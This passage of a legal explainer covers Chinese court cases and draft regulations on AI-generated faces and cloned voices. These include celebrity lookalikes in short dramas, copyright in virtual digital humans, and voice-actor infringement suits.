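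An AI-generated face can sometimes plausibly resemble a celebrity's by coincidence. In *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (市象, 2026), a producer says his team often gets warnings about celebrity lookalikes even though it owns its scripts and has licensed its actors' faces. A single frame can trigger a warning. Image models also tend to produce similar, conventionally attractive faces, because such faces are common in their training data.

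Other evidence makes the defence of accidental resemblance harder to believe. The head of one studio told Beijing Daily that characters' faces tend to change between scenes, so producers give the model a fixed "visual anchor". The quickest way to get one is to use photographs of a real actor, influencer or private person from several angles. A resemblance in one frame could well be accidental, but one that lasts for whole scenes needs more explanation. A producer who used no photograph may still have copied a face, because in a test described by Legal Daily, several image generators produced highly recognisable celebrities from their names alone. A producer who ignores a warning can no longer say that the resemblance was unforeseeable.

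Court awards have been small, but a producer can lose much more if a platform removes a drama the producer has already paid to promote. Editors told Beijing Daily that removal can waste millions of yuan in promotion. By comparison, an actor or model charges about 800 to 1,000 yuan to license their face for one drama.

#### Zhao Liying's suit

The next important ruling may come from the Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing, where the actress Zhao Liying has sued over dramas on Hongguo, a popular short-drama app. The defendants are the app's operator, its sole shareholder Beijing Douyin Information Service, and an individual surnamed Shi. Zhao alleges that some dramas blended her facial features into their characters without permission and some used her portrait on their covers. The court heard the case online on 10 November 2026, according to China Youth Daily's *“赵丽颖起诉红果短剧”，引关注* (2026).

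The court had not ruled by 23 November, when a Zhejiang Daily commentary, *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026), discussed the case. ifeng's *赵丽颖把红果短剧告了，抖音关联公司也成被告* (2026) notes that no public court document has confirmed the face-swapping allegations.

The case could clarify how much a platform must check before anyone complains. Lin Feiran, a lawyer interviewed by China Youth Daily, expects the court to treat the two companies differently. Hongguo reviews dramas before it releases them, so it may be unable to rely on the notice rules that protect neutral services. Those rules may protect Douyin, which stores other people's videos, unless the infringement was obvious or its algorithm spread the material.

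On 17 November Hongguo announced that it had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works suspected of infringing portrait rights, 99 per cent of them on its own initiative. The company can cite this as evidence of care, but Zhao can argue that it shows Hongguo knew of the problem and could detect it, which would make it harder to excuse missing an obvious copy.

### Does "identifiable equals infringement" describe the new rule?

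Wu Xiaolin, a Beijing lawyer, told Chen that the 2026 Opinions had established the standard "identifiable equals infringement" for AI short dramas. This is a useful warning to producers, who cannot escape liability just by changing a nose or making the character look slightly younger if the public still recognises the actor.

As a statement of law it is too broad, because Article 4 has other conditions:

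- **Consent.** An actor who licenses a digital double is identifiable, but the licensed use does not infringe. The scope of the licence matters. When the streaming company iQiyi announced that more than 100 performers had joined its AI library, several denied having authorised AI use of their likeness. The company then explained that joining only showed interest and that each use needed its own contract, according to Legal Daily.
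- **Statutory exceptions.** The Code's exceptions, such as the one for news reporting, still apply.
- **Processing of that person's name, portrait or similar material.** A truly accidental lookalike may fall outside Article 4 for this reason. It is unclear whether it would be enough that the person's photographs were somewhere in the model's training data.
- **Use and publication.** The rule on images requires both. Sun's private messages to Cheng might not count as publication, but they still infringed general personality rights.

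Even when all these conditions are met, a claim for damages normally requires fault.

The slogan also doesn't cover people who are no longer identifiable. Liao was not recognisable in the templates, but the company had processed her personal information unlawfully. A producer who follows the slogan alone might take footage of an actor, replace the face and assume the result is lawful.

When software blends several faces, it can be hard to judge whether a person is identifiable. Lin says a court can decide clear cases by looking at the images and can use a forensic assessment when the parties dispute the resemblance. Another lawyer, interviewed in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026), says viewers' comments also help. A film star can collect such comments much more easily than someone whose face only friends and colleagues would know.

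## What protects virtual digital humans and cloned voices?

Legal protection depends mainly on whether people can recognise a real person in the figure or voice. Nobody has a portrait right in the face of a virtual digital human that a design team invented, and its makers rely mostly on copyright. A real person whom software copies can rely on personality rights. Both kinds of claim can arise from one figure, for instance if an actor provides the voice for an invented face.

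### An invented figure as a work of art

On 18 August 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced a ruling on two virtual digital humans, identified as A and B in the court's summary. Four organisations had jointly made them, and A had more than 4.4 million followers. Sun, a former employee of one of the co-producers, sold models of both figures on a computer graphics website. The copyright owner and the company that operated the figures sued Sun and the website.

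China IP Law Update's *Digital Avatars are Works of Art and Protected by Copyright* sets out the arguments in English. Sun argued that the claimants owned only a head model, while the model on sale showed a whole body, and that the two looked little alike. The court disagreed, holding that A's whole body and B's head were works of art because the team had made its own aesthetic choices about line, colour and design. Sun's models matched them in facial features, hair, ornaments and clothing, and especially in how these elements were combined.

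The claim to A's body rested on a short video, part of which the team had filmed with a real person's body. The court held that the picture still showed A's design, not that person's natural features. *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a casebook from the Beijing city authorities, also lists scans, apparently of a human model, among the production materials. Starting from a real body therefore does not rule out copyright. But if viewers could recognise the model in the finished figure, the model might have a portrait claim against the copyright owner.

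The website said nobody had notified it before the lawsuit. It reviewed uploads, blocked keywords and ran regular checks, and it argued that the figures were too little known for its staff to spot a copy. The court cleared it after considering the type of service, how far the website had intervened in the material, whether it profited directly, and how popular the figures and Sun's models were. Unlike the company behind the AI companion app, the website had not organised users to create the infringing material.

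Sun had to pay 15,000 yuan (10,000 for A and 5,000 for B) and lost an appeal. The sum is small for a figure with millions of followers, partly because the court ruled only on the copyright in the artwork. The casebook explains that copyright can also protect a virtual human's software, and trade secret law can protect its confidential algorithms and data, but the court did not decide those questions. The casebook also warns against using a figure's usual hire fee to measure the loss, since such fees often include scriptwriting, filming and advertising.

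### The person behind the avatar

In 2023, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered who owns a virtual human's performance, which is a separate question from who owns the copyright in its appearance. The case concerned Ada, a virtual human made by the technology company Mofa (魔珐). An actress surnamed Xu had supplied Ada's movements through motion capture, which records a person's movements and transfers them to a digital figure. Another company reposted Mofa's videos of Ada with its own branding, and Mofa sued. Its claims included performers' rights, which protect a performance separately from the copyright in what is performed.

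The court held that Ada could not be a performer, because what looked like Ada's performance was a digital reproduction of Xu's. Xu was the performer, but her agreement with Mofa, her employer, gave the company the economic rights in her performance, so Mofa could enforce them. The court awarded Mofa 120,000 yuan, and the defendant's appeal failed.

The Beijing casebook likewise says that the human who drives an avatar, known in the industry as the 中之人 ("person inside"), has performers' rights if the performance meets the conditions in the Copyright Law. It says the performer and the operator should agree on permitted uses and a share of the income. Under Article 40 of that law, employed performers keep the right to be named and to stop others from distorting their performance. The remaining rights go to the employer unless a contract provides otherwise.

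If the streamer who voices an invented avatar resigns, the operator may own the avatar's face and the old videos, but it would probably need the streamer's consent to train a speech generator on those videos and keep the avatar talking in the same voice. An avatar that runs entirely on software has no human performer, so on the reasoning in Ada's case, its operator has no performers' rights to acquire and must rely on copyright in the design and the videos.

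### An actor's screen image in a game

The actor Yang played a role in a well-known film. A company developed a game on the same theme, with a character that closely resembled Yang in the role, and used the character in advertising. Yang sued for infringement of his portrait right, arguing that consumers would assume he was working with the company.

According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary, the company pointed to differences in the eyes, the lines under them, the eyebrows, nose, ears, face shape and skin colour. The company also argued Yang was stretching the portrait right to cover a fictional role.

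The court held that an actor's image in a role is protected if people can identify the actor from it. It treated the game character and the screen image as identical if the resemblance was clear and recognisable, so the list of differences did not help the company. Yang won an apology and compensation, and neither side appealed.

The ruling did not give Yang ownership of the role. An actor who played a part behind a mask might fail the same test, because the public would recognise the character, not the actor. The film's producer may also own copyright in the character's design, in which case a game company needs permission from both the actor and the producer.

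### How Yin's recording became a voice product

Yin, a voice actor, found that videos on several popular apps used a voice like hers, although she had never recorded the words. She traced it to a text-to-speech product, which reads aloud whatever a user types. Five companies had played a part in bringing it to users:

1. A media company had commissioned recordings from Yin and owned the copyright in them.
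2. It passed the audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company turned a single recording into a text-to-speech product.
3. The software company sold the product through a cloud platform run by another company.
4. A distributor ordered the product from the software company for a customer, an "intelligent technology" company.
5. That customer connected the product to its own platform without altering the voice, and its users made the videos.

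Yin claimed 600,000 yuan. The technology company said it had lawfully bought the voice from the software company, which said it had obtained the voice from the media company, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld*. The media company relied on its copyright.

In its judgment of 23 April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court first asked whether people could recognise Yin in the synthetic voice by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. Timbre is the quality that makes two people sound different when they speak the same words at the same pitch. The judges compared the two voices in court and found them highly consistent on all three. According to the court's summary, the software company had used only Yin's voice to develop the product. That made the link easier to prove than it would be for a generator that blends many speakers.

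The court then rejected the media company's defence, holding that its copyright gave it no power to license AI use of Yin's voice. This makes sense because copyright in a recording covers only copies of what Yin said in the studio, whereas the product could make her appear to say anything. Her agreement to record one script was not consent to that use, so the media company had no such permission to pass on.

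The court divided the remedies as follows:

| Company | Apology to Yin | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | No | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Yes | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the media company |
| Cloud platform operator | No | None |
| Distributor | No | None |
| Technology company | Yes | None |

Damages depended on fault. According to WIPO's summary, the technology company did not know that Yin had not consented, and had paid a reasonable price for a product it could reasonably believe was authorised. It therefore did not have to pay damages, but the court ordered it to apologise because it had still used her voice. The media company was at fault and had to pay damages. It did not have to apologise because Yin had asked only the software and technology companies for an apology.

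The court made no separate order to stop the infringement because the products were no longer available. It based the damages on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the material. Nobody appealed.

The outcome is fairly generous to innocent buyers. A company that bought Yin's voice today might find the defence harder to use, because the case was widely publicised and buyers of lifelike synthetic voices now have more reason to ask for the speaker's written consent.

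### A merchant's duty to check a cloned voice

Li's case illustrates when a company should have asked about permission. In 2024 Li, who was well known in education and parenting, found that a company was selling family education books through videos that combined footage of Li's talks with a synthetic voice that closely resembled Li's. A commissioned online promoter had posted the videos. Li sued the company, arguing that viewers would think Li had endorsed the books.

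The Beijing Internet Court found that the voice matched Li's in timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. It also considered that Li was known for advice on raising children and that the videos sold books on that subject, which made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li. The videos infringed both Li's portrait right and voice interests.

According to the court's summary, the company was jointly liable with the promoter because they had published the videos for a shared commercial purpose, the company earned money from them, and the platform's rules and permissions allowed the company to review them. Since the videos made heavy use of Li's face and voice, the company should have foreseen the risk and checked whether Li had agreed. The court held that a merchant cannot escape liability just because it cooperated passively or took no part in making a video. It ordered the company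 to apologise and pay compensation, and neither side appealed.

The technology company in Yin's case had bought a voice product through ordinary commercial channels, with no sign of whose voice it was. But the bookseller's videos showed the person who had not given permission. A merchant has less reason than the bookseller to be suspicious if its promoter uses an unfamiliar synthetic voice with no face or name attached.

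### A voice actor who lost

Recognition can be a serious obstacle for people who are heard but rarely seen. Shi, another professional voice actor, sued a company, claiming that a voice in its dubbing app was a clone of Shi's. Shi said that competition from the AI voice had reduced Shi's income and asked for about 80,000 yuan, including legal fees. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The company's lawyer describes the case in the Beijing casebook.

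Shi's main technical evidence came from a voice comparison tool that rated the two voices 88 to 95 per cent similar. The company ran the same tool on a man's voice and a woman's and got more than 60 per cent. The court found the tool too unreliable to prove infringement by itself. It asked instead whether ordinary people could identify Shi just by listening, and concluded that they could not, partly because Shi changed voice to suit each script.

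This test was harder to meet than the one in Yin's case, where recognition by people in the relevant field could be enough. Shi's colleagues might have recognised a voice that the public did not. Even the company's lawyer suggests that courts could consider recognition within the industry when the claimant is a voice actor or a streamer. The test in Yin's case fits the harm better, since a voice actor's customers are the people most likely to know the voice and replace it with a cheaper copy.

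The evidence may explain the different results as much as the test does. Yin could trace the product to her own recording. Shi had no comparable proof of copying, and the company produced recording agreements and authorisations for its source material. The court added that, without evidence of infringement, people must tolerate synthetic voices that are reasonably similar to their own. A voice actor who suspects cloning therefore needs to find out where the training material came from, which is difficult when the developer holds the records.

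### The draft measures on virtual digital humans

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released draft measures on virtual digital humans on 3 April 2026. They would require a company to get consent before building a copy of a real person.

In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, Chen Bing (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, describes the draft's central rule, which would bar anyone from using a particular person's portrait, voice or similar information to model a virtual human without that person's consent. This rule is broader than the draft's requirement of separate consent, which covers only sensitive personal information. The draft also covers the use of dead people's identities and protects well-known stage names, pen names and online names, as 段 and colleagues note. A virtual human would have to carry a prominent label throughout, identifying it as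 a digital human.

The duty to cancel a virtual human when the person it depicts withdraws consent could go further than the Civil Code's rules on portrait licences. Under Article 1022, a person with good reason can end a fixed-term portrait licence early, but may have to compensate the other side. A company that builds a costly digital double of an actor will want to know whether it could still claim compensation if the actor withdrew consent.

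The draft divides responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the content. A shop that rents a digital presenter would count as a user and would share the provider's duties to disclose that the presenter is virtual, review its content and respond to emergencies. If the bookseller's videos in Li's case used a virtual human, the bookseller could not avoid such duties by outsourcing production.

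Cloned voices without a visible figure may fall outside these rules. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (Huang Chunlin, 2026), a lawyer's guide for retailers, reproduces the definition, which covers virtual figures that simulate human appearance. Yin's voice product had no face or body, so someone in her position would still depend on the Civil Code and the law on personal information.

The measures were still a draft on 5 August 2026, when Chen Bing called for the government to put them into effect soon.
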